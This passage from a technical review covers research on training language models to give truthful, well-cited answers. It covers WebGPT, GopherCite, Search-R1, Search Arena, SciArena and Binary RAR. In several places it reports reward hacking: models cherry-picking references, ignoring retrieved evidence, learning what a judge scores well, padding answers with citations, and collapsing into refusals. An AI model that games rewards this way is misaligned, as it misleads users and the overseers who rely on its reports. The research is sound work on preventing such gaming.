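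They also warn that their procedure gives the model an incentive to cherry-pick. A labeler sees only the references that the model chose, so a convincing but one-sided selection earns a high reward. WebGPT already tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. Citations make its answers look more authoritative too, so readers may trust them too much. (Votes on cited answers in public arenas later gave some evidence of what readers reward.)

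### GopherCite's quotes and its option to decline

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, simplified the search and focused on the evidence. GopherCite passes the user's question to Google unchanged and gives long stretches of the resulting pages to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. The model writes a claim, the title of a document and a quote from it. The system restricts the quote to text that appears in that document, so it is always genuine. The claim is not restricted, so the researchers needed people to judge whether the quote supported it.

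Raters answered two questions about each response:

- **Is it plausible?** It should be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- **Is it supported?** The quote must be enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. A rater who knows the answer to be false, or needs more information, should mark it unsupported.

A response can pass either test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page containing the same claim. Raters marked this answer supported but not plausible, since it does not explain why. When asked for the day on which the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines that contain no date. Raters marked this answer plausible but unsupported.

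As written, this definition of "supported" is stricter than the one in the earlier sections, because an answer that the rater knows to be false should fail even if the document backs it. Raters did not always apply it that way.

Raters also picked the better of two responses, and a reward model was trained on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, it was given only the claim and the quote, so it could not detect when the rest of the page contradicted them. The table gives the share of responses that were both plausible and supported, on 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5.

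| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on well-rated examples, one attempt | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human annotators' answer and evidence | 83.5% | n/a |

All four versions of the model read pages from Google, so the differences again come from training and selection. As with WebGPT, choosing the best of many attempts helped more than reinforcement learning did. Two of the versions choose this way, but the test had so few questions that the margins of error, six to eight points either way, are too wide to tell which of the two is better.

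GopherCite can also use the reward model to decide when to decline a question. If even the best response scores below a threshold, the system can return "I don't know". When GopherCite declined about 30% of questions, the share of good responses among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. Choosing which questions to decline by reward score worked better than choosing by the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

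Declining also loses some good responses. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, answering everything gives 80 good responses and 20 bad ones. Declining 30 leaves 63 good and 7 bad, so the system loses 17 good responses and avoids 13 bad ones. The trade-off is better on ELI5, where declining loses 11 good responses and avoids 19 bad ones. Under the scoring rule from the first section, counting a good response as right, declining lowers the Natural Questions score from 0.80 to 0.63 if bad responses carry no penalty. With a 3-point penalty for each bad response, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.42.

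### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA. One set of ratings covered each answer together with its quote, and another covered the answer alone, with the dataset's correct and incorrect answers for reference.

| | Plausible and supported | True | Informative | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher, without documents | n/a | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
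| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Well over half of GopherCite's answers were judged plausible and supported, but fewer than a quarter were true. GopherCite also gave true answers less often than plain Gopher, probably in part because it almost never avoided the question.

Raters marked some of GopherCite's claims as supported even though their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true. For example, GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen burn such houses.

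The required format makes this worse. If no page in the search results states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. But when asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because someone had written an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%. Other true claims have no short quotation to support them. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require checking every president's occupations.

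WebGPT's 54% and GopherCite's 22% on the same benchmark are hard to compare directly because different people rated the two systems under different procedures. Some of the gap may still be real. WebGPT could combine several sources, and its labelers rated how trustworthy the sources were and accepted common knowledge without a citation.

Another problem is that GopherCite writes the claim first and picks the quote afterwards. Menick and colleagues say their method doesn't try to ensure that the quote is the reason for the claim, so a quote can support an answer that the model reached some other way. This matters more in newer systems, which produce a long record of searches and reasoning before they answer.

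### Rewarding only the final answer

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models that search several times before answering. In Search-R1 (2025), a common example, the model writes out its reasoning, issues a query and receives passages, repeating these steps until it gives a short answer. It earns a reward if that answer exactly matches the reference answer. This isn't preference training, because nobody judges which of two answers is better, but it uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as WebGPT.

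*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Search-R1 and simpler methods, averaged over seven question sets. All the methods use the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

| Method | Exactly right |
| --- | --- |
| No search, no extra training | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One search before answering, no extra training | 30.4% |
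| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

Training alone adds 9.5 points and search alone adds 12.3. Search-R1 gains 25 points, slightly more than the sum of those gains, perhaps because training also teaches the model what to search for and when to search again.

The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. According to *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical question answering, such rewards allow a model to retrieve evidence, ignore it and guess from its parametric knowledge.

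Preference training can have the same weakness. *RIMS* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains small models on pairs of responses to questions with retrieved documents. It produces the preferred response by showing the model the correct answer, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and keeping the response if its final answer matches. The reasoning may then justify the answer the model was given, whether or not the documents support it.

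### Measuring unfaithful steps

Zhou and colleagues measured how often the written steps fit together by splitting each record into its parts and checking three links. They checked whether each search query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved text, and whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the first two in the results below, and they used a simple text match for the third. The questions come from HotpotQA, where an answer usually requires facts from two articles. ReSearch and DeSA are two other systems that learned to search by reinforcement learning.

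| | Right answer | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Answer appears in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with a reward for correct layout | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The systems are within three points of each other on accuracy but far apart on the other measures, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reader can follow the steps. The version of Search-R1 with a layout reward often issued its next query without writing anything about the documents it had just retrieved, and continued until it ran out of searches and had to answer.

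A low score means that a person checking the answer often can't see how the evidence led to it. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the documents, because they stay in its input and can influence the answer even if the written reasoning never mentions them.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with two additional rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{link}} .$$

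$R_{\text{evidence}}$ rewards reasoning that uses the retrieved text, and $R_{\text{link}}$ rewards a final answer that appears in the reasoning. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a right answer with unfaithful steps earns 1.00 and a wrong answer with perfect steps earns 0.07, so the new rewards mainly separate answers that are equally right or equally wrong. Calling Claude at every step of training would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller model on 24,000 of Claude's judgments. The smaller model's judgments matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples.

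| Average over seven question sets | Right answer | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Answer appears in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With both added rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |
| With the evidence reward only | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |

The paper reports these gains in faithfulness in relative terms, as about 14% and 7.7%, which are 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points. The gains also varied by dataset. With the evidence reward alone, use of retrieved text rose from 76.2% to 93.3% on Natural Questions but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several facts.

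Some of the improvement in faithfulness may come from the model learning what the judge scores highly, because the same small judge supplied the evidence reward during training and graded the trained model. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the reference answers. It rose by a little over one point, and three repeated runs with the evidence reward scored between 44.2% and 44.6%.

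The timing of the rewards also mattered. The researchers withheld them during the first pass through the training data, then phased them in. When they applied the evidence reward from the start, use of retrieved text reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%, about the same as ordinary Search-R1. They think the model learned to score well with the judge before it had explored enough ways of finding answers.

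### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, removed searching from the experiment by giving Qwen2.5 models a fixed set of documents, some relevant and some distracting. They trained the models to write a plan, list the documents they would use, explain their reasoning with citations, and give an answer. The training set held 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

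Most of the reward came from mechanical checks of the format, the answer and the list of documents. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, supplied a faithfulness reward based on whether the reasoning followed the plan, cited only the listed documents, made claims those documents supported, and led to the answer. The researchers also trained models without this reward to isolate its effect. Each cell below gives the 7-billion-weight model's share of correct answers, then the share of its responses that the judge passed as faithful.

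| | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 35.8% / 58.5% | 56.5% / 83.3% | 57.9% / 76.9% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 51.5% / 82.0% | 62.5% / 94.8% | 76.5% / 94.7% |
| Trained with it | 53.1% / 83.9% | 64.1% / 96.3% | 78.2% / 96.8% |

Over 12 comparisons, using four response formats, the faithfulness reward raised accuracy by 1.75 points on average and faithfulness by 1.89, and neither fell in any of them. But most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers and correct lists of documents. On MuSiQue, faithfulness rose by 25.4 points in total, and 23.5 of those appeared in the model trained without the faithfulness reward. Rewarding correct lists requires someone to label the relevant documents in advance, as these benchmarks do, but few companies have such labels for their own files.

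Confirming a difference of less than two points would also take repeated training runs. Liu and colleagues tested each question ten times, which averages out random variation in the answers but not in training. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose actions instead of answering from documents, results varied more between accuracy-only training runs that differed only in their random seeds than between runs with different rewards. That study's faithfulness reward produced no measurable improvement in faithfulness. Like Zhou and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used the same judge to help train the model and to grade it, though two human annotators agreed with 93% of its decisions on 500 responses, all from MuSiQue.

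Judges also make training slower and more expensive. *SOAR* (2026) proposes removing the judge and having the model mark the source of its knowledge as it reasons. Some researchers keep a judge but show the documents only to it, so the documents affect the reward but never enter the model's input.

The benefit of this training depends on model size. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues trained, with half a billion weights, got almost every question wrong when it had to write the full plan and citations. In summarization, by contrast, small models gained the most from preference training. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach models to prefer a faithful summary over a copy with planted errors. With DPO, the half-billion-weight model scored 0.77 for faithfulness, compared with 0.73 after ordinary fine-tuning on good summaries.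 Both methods produced scores of 0.93 at 3 billion weights and 0.96 at 7 billion, where the model had scored 0.95 before any fine-tuning.

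## Search Arena: what people reward in answers with citations

Developers can also train reward models on votes from people who compare chatbots on a public website. Unlike the raters for WebGPT and GopherCite, these voters have no instructions to check answers against their evidence. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected such votes on models with web search and estimated which features of an answer were associated with winning.

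### What the votes cover

On the Search Arena site, a visitor asks a question, and two anonymous models search the web and answer side by side with clickable citations. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Arena (2026), the site's operator, listed 183,043 votes and 19 models by 29 January 2026, so the published analysis describes early users and models.

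Users asked for a specific fact in only 19.3% of the questions. In the rest, they asked for things like analysis, recommendations or troubleshooting, where there is often no single right answer. Their votes rank models very differently from a factual test. On 500 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o mini with search got 91.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search got 90.6%. In the arena, GPT-4o mini won 29.3% of its comparisons and Gemini won 66.7%.

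Voters do seem to value what retrieval adds to factual answers. In a separate test on a general chat site, voters compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with and without search. Overall the two versions were about even, with 143 wins for search, 156 for no search and 245 ties. On questions that asked for a fact, though, voters favored the version with search, probably for its content, since the researchers had switched off inline citations.

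### Turning a coefficient into a win rate

To separate a feature such as length from the general quality of the models, the researchers add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the feature's values in the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the coefficient estimated from the votes. The formula for $z$ comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which analyzes the general-purpose Chatbot Arena. Miroyan and colleagues follow that paper's method.

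Because of this scaling, $z$ depends on the relative difference in citations. Nine citations against three give a ratio of 6/12, or 0.5, and so do six against two. LMSYS does not define the outer "normalize", but it most likely means dividing by the standard deviation, which would make one unit of $z$ a typical difference between two paired answers. In that case, the citation coefficient of 0.209 means that, between equal models, an answer one unit ahead would win with probability $\sigma(0.209)$, or about 55% of the time. If there were no further rescaling, one unit would be the largest possible difference, between an answer with citations and an answer with none, and 55% would be the highest win rate that citation count could produce between equal models.

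| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Win rate with one unit more, models otherwise equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Citations that contradict their claim | not significant | n/a |

Search Arena's voters preferred longer answers, and length had the largest coefficient in predicting their votes. The effect was weaker when they wanted a fact, with a coefficient of 0.156. Length also had the largest coefficient in Chatbot Arena, where LMSYS measured 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for any kind of formatting. When LMSYS corrected its ranking for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

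These are correlations, and the citation coefficient probably reflects several things. Longer answers have room for more citations, and Miroyan and colleagues appear to have estimated the effects of length and citations in separate regressions. A wider search also produces more citations. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to retrieve more web text and 57.6% by default, but voters may have liked the extra information more than the extra links. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited fewer sources than Gemini 2.5 Flash and won far more often, so adding citations doesn't guarantee a win.

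Answers won slightly more often when they cited technical sites, blogs or social media, and slightly less often when they cited Wikipedia. When the researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia, they found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old to cover the current events it asked about.

### Citations that don't support the claim

To find out whether voters prefer answers whose citations support the claims, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of question and downloaded the cited pages, which gave them 780 conversations and over 20,000 documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims with their citations, then labeled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Experts checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no rate of agreement.

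Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between the two and may be swayed by the mere presence of a citation.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. If each of the 780 conversations had one vote, the margin of error on each coefficient is about 0.14 either way, by a rough calculation. Users could therefore value supporting citations noticeably more than irrelevant ones without the analysis detecting it. The lack of a detected effect for contradictions is even harder to interpret, because contradictions are probably rare, which would make the estimate noisy. The data do show no visible penalty for irrelevant citations.

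The "irrelevant" label also covers both citations to loosely related pages and citations for inferences that go slightly beyond the source. In either case, a voter who finds the claim useful may reward the answer despite the citation.

The votes are noisy. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, leaving out ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Some disagreement is natural, since only the person who asked knows what they wanted. Random voting would pull every coefficient toward zero, but it wouldn't make a feature that voters dislike look like one they reward.

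### Researchers voting on scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern among researchers. The study recruited 102 people with at least two peer-reviewed publications each, gave them an hour of training, and had them ask questions about scientific literature. For each question, the system retrieved 30 excerpts from papers and gave the same excerpts to two models. It removed formatting from the answers so headings and bold text could not influence the 20,832 votes.

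The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to label the citations behind 3,000 votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant and contradicting ones, counted together, had a coefficient of −0.154. If the scaling is the same as in Search Arena, one more unit of supporting citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, and one more unit of irrelevant or contradicting ones lowers it to about 46%. The coefficient was only 0.039 for the total number of citations and 0.141 for length.

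With 3,000 votes, the margin of error should be about half that of Search Arena's attribution analysis, and the gap between 0.155 and −0.154 is far too large to be noise. The votes were also more consistent. A second expert agreed with the first on 82% of a sample, and people who rejudged a pair at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of these votes, along with 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 31 annotators who had or were pursuing PhDs. Both groups of annotators had access to the cited sources. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether citations supported their claims. They measured how many there were and how evenly they were spread over different sources, using the entropy

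$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four different papers give 2 bits, and four citations to one paper give 0.

On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in citations lowered it by 3.5 points. On ResearchQA the effects were larger, at +11.7 and −6.5 points.

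This seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for citation count in the same SciArena votes, probably because Hou and colleagues held diversity constant. An answer that cites each of four papers three times has 12 citations but the same 2 bits of diversity as an answer that cites each paper once. So the result from Hou and colleagues probably means that researchers dislike repeated citations to the same papers. It doesn't show that researchers prefer answers based on fewer sources. Once the analysis accounted for how much unique content an answer had, longer answers had no reliable advantage on SciArena, but they still had a large one on ResearchQA.

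### Does checking explain the difference?

Perhaps raters reward support only when they check it. Search Arena's users could also open the cited pages, so the contrast would have to come from how often people checked. Neither analysis uses data on which sources the voters opened.

Other explanations are possible. A researcher who knows the field may notice, without opening a paper, that an answer misdescribes it. The hour of training may have made SciArena's raters more careful. The two projects also used different models to label citations. Finally, SciArena's negative coefficient covers contradictions as well as irrelevant citations, so contradictions may account for part of it.

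ResearchQA adds evidence from answers that had citation numbers with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Readers can see such mismatches without opening a source, so the result is consistent with people penalizing the citation errors they notice. It doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

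The explanation is plausible but unproven, and an experiment could test it directly. Researchers would replace some supporting citations with irrelevant ones, then show the same answers to two randomly chosen groups. One group would see a passage from the cited source beside each claim, and the other would see only a link. If checking matters, the irrelevant citations should reduce an answer's votes more in the first group. Recording which links people open would also show whether those in the second group who checked the sources voted like the first group.

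### Model judges and the look of a citation

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers, without the cited sources, to four open models: the general-purpose models Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and Skywork-Critic, which was trained as a reward model. The table shows how many percentage points an increase of one standard deviation in each feature added to an answer's chance of winning on SciArena.

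| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen3 | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models gave more weight to diversity than the researchers did, although they couldn't read any of the sources. On ResearchQA, the three general-purpose models also favored longer answers, and none of the four penalized mismatched citations as strongly as people did.

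Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists in ResearchQA while leaving the answers unchanged. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the publication years lowered every judge's rate of choosing the answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong but possible years lowered it more than years in the future, which are obviously impossible. Swapping the links, so that each title had another paper's web address, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. A wrong link may well be the most serious of these faults for a reader who wants to check a claim, but the judges could not open the links and could only react to how the references looked.

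These biases affect how well a model can replace a human rater. Zhao and colleagues tested model judges on 2,000 SciArena votes, and the best one, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher who voted in 65.1% of cases.

### What a reward model would learn from these votes

In the Bradley-Terry model, a coefficient is a difference in reward, so the figures above suggest roughly what a model would learn from each set of votes. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a model on the votes. With Search Arena's votes, one more unit of irrelevant citations adds 0.273 to the reward, about 96% of what supporting citations add. Irrelevant citations are also easier to produce, because the model doesn't have to find a page that backs the claim. Reinforcement learning with such a reward would probably produce longer answers with more citations, whether or not the citations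 were good. With SciArena's votes, bad citations would lower the reward.

Even when trained on SciArena's votes, a reward model needs the cited text to judge whether it supports the claim. If the model receives only the answer, it will learn whatever surface features correlate with support. GopherCite's reward model at least received the quote together with the claim.

Developers can correct for a known bias statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers with those of a baseline model. It fits a regression to the judge's choices and uses it to predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been the same length. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The same correction for citation count would remove the reward for padding an answer with citations, but also some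 of the reward for finding more evidence, because both raise the count.

It is better to collect votes that depend on whether the cited sources support the claims. Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters explicit criteria for judging citations and tools that show the key passages from each source. They also advise giving model judges access to the cited documents, and choosing a judge by its biases as well as by how often it agrees with people. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining a model of human preferences with separate measures of factual accuracy and of whether citations match their claims. A developer could then reward an answer for being pleasant to read without letting that make up for a citation that doesn't support its claim.

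## Binary retrieval-augmented reward: using documents to train a model

Readers' votes are a weak signal of whether an answer is true, because voters may not check it. Developers can instead have a model compare each answer with web pages and use the result as the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call their version binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. Unlike standard retrieval-augmented generation, it uses retrieval only during training, to set the reward, and the trained model answers from its weights alone. The method keeps the reinforcement learning stage of preference training but replaces the reward model with a fact-check.

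### From web pages to a reward

The researchers started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and had GPT-4.1 pick out prompts whose answers contain checkable facts. For each prompt they searched Google, using the answer recorded in WildChat as the query, and stored up to ten of the pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three. Training then repeats four steps:

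1. The model writes several answers to a prompt from memory.
2. For each answer, BM25 picks the eight best-matching passages from that prompt's stored pages.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

The verifier's instructions allow omissions. They also allow claims that the passages don't mention.

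Checking a whole answer at once made training two to four times faster than checking it claim by claim. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes saving time differently, by replacing retrieval during training with a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a reward model for truthfulness.

### Group-relative policy optimization

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since any answer to an easy question would earn it. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second large network to estimate what reward to expect. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues used, compares answers to the same prompt instead. If $n$ answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

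$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)} .$$

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. A cap limits the size of each update, and the usual KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

The experiments used eight answers per prompt, but this example uses four for simplicity. Suppose the model doesn't know someone's birthday and writes three wrong dates and one "I don't know". No page can contradict "I don't know", so its reward is 1. The four rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. "I don't know" gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong date gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$.

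| Four answers to one question | Rewards | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three wrong, one "I don't know" | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Two right, one wrong, one "I don't know" | 1, 1, 0, 1 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| Three right, one "I don't know" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | all zero |
| Four wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | all zero |

The last row shows a weakness of all-or-nothing rewards. If every sampled answer fails, the model learns nothing from the prompt. *SEVA* (2026), which trains models to verify facts, describes this failure in tasks where a model rarely gets every required part right. It gives partial credit to avoid the problem.

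### One false claim among ten

The main alternative is a continuous reward such as VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and computes the share that search results support. If an answer has nine true claims and one false one, and the stored pages contradict the false one, VeriScore gives it 0.9 and Binary RAR gives it 0.

Removing the false claim from an answer with nine true ones raises either score to 1. But the model can also raise VeriScore by adding ten more true claims, relevant or not, which brings it to 19/20, or 0.95, while Binary RAR stays at 0. Even without this padding, VeriScore can reward the flawed answer, because training compares each answer with the others in its group. If the other three answers each score 0.7, the flawed answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a flawless answer gets under Binary RAR when the other three fail. Training then makes the false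 claim more likely along with the nine true ones.

Binary RAR has the opposite bias, toward answers that make fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct about 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims only about 21% of the time.

### Why the model doesn't always abstain

A right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, so a model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score. The KL penalty is the main safeguard against this. The formula given earlier for the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. This factor is the same for right answers and "I don't know", so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. If the reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 30% and abstains 10%, removing the wrong answers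 leaves about 86% right and 14% abstaining.

Real training only approximates this, because on a new question the model has to use its own uncertainty to predict whether its answer will be wrong. The model also needs to abstain occasionally before training starts, or there would be no "I don't know" to reinforce. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained and could express uncertainty.

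The safeguard depends on the size of the penalty. In one test with $\beta$ at 0.001, the model gave very short, uninformative answers, and raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. (The main 8-billion-weight model used 0.001 without that problem, so the test was probably on the smaller model.) In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained KnowRL, a system whose reward for correctness is 2 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With the published learning rate, or without a preliminary fine-tuning stage, the model collapsed into refusing to answer, even though right answers earned more.

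### Results on Qwen3

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with four other ways of training the same models. For supervised fine-tuning, they sampled eight answers per prompt and trained on the one with the highest share of supported claims. For DPO, they paired the two answers that differed most in that share, provided their lengths were within 10% of each other. The other two methods used reinforcement learning, with either VeriScore or a model's rating of overall quality as the reward. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight model:

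| | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Average on ten general benchmarks | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Quality rating as reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

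The first column averages two test sets, one of biographies and one covering many kinds of people, places and things. The drop in long-form errors looks larger in the paper's introduction, from 76.2% to 45.8%, but those figures are for biographies alone.

On long answers, Binary RAR beat VeriScore by only three points. Its advantage was clearer on short questions and on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the quality of answers. The 4-billion-weight model showed a similar pattern. Binary RAR reduced its long-form errors from 66.2% to 37.7%, compared with 46.9% for VeriScore, and its wrong short answers from 68.7% to 41.9%, compared with 62.2% for VeriScore.

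Most of the improvement came from leaving information out. The larger model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, it replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". The table covers PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. Some entries are calculated from the published rates.

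| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The model has a useful ability to identify PopQA questions it would get wrong. It answered 18% of the questions correctly, compared with about 10% if it had skipped the same number at random. But it still guesses too often when wrong answers are penalized heavily. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, its score rises from −1.93 to −0.62, which is still below the 0 it would get by skipping every question.

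The general benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the benchmarks. This rule limited how far the scores could fall.

### What the reward can't teach or detect

When the researchers required an answer to every question, the larger model's accuracy rose from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after it on PopQA, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. Training changed when the model answered but left its knowledge about the same. Like a preference comparison, a reward of 0 doesn't supply the right answer, so the model can reliably learn only to abstain on questions about events after its cutoff. If a country elects a new president after training, nothing in that training would lead a model that was confident about the old one to abstain. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, could update their system by swapping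 the index.

Errors in the stored pages can also cause errors in the reward. If a page calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" can earn a reward of 1 and the correct answer, "Canberra", a reward of 0. Using a chatbot's answer as the search query may make this worse, because the search is likely to find pages that agree with the answer even where it is wrong.

The reward doesn't penalize claims that no passage addresses. An invented childhood story about a minor politician earns a reward of 1 as long as no passage contradicts it. Dropping prompts with few pages doesn't fix this, and it removes the obscure subjects on which models are most likely to invent things.

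This leniency is reasonable, though, because requiring support would punish many true claims whose evidence the search missed. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The long-form tests of Binary RAR suggest that the model didn't exploit the leniency much. In those tests, a claim counted as false unless the evidence supported it, and the judge was different from the one used in training, yet the error rate still fell sharply.

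### How models game factuality rewards

Chen and colleagues found that their VeriScore-trained model drifted toward vague, trivially true statements and irrelevant facts. They also tried three rewards between VeriScore and their own: VeriScore rounded to 0 or 1, the share of claims that nothing contradicts, and a 0–10 rating from the same verifier. All three lowered answer quality, so the benefit seems to come from combining a judgment of the whole answer with a yes-or-no score.

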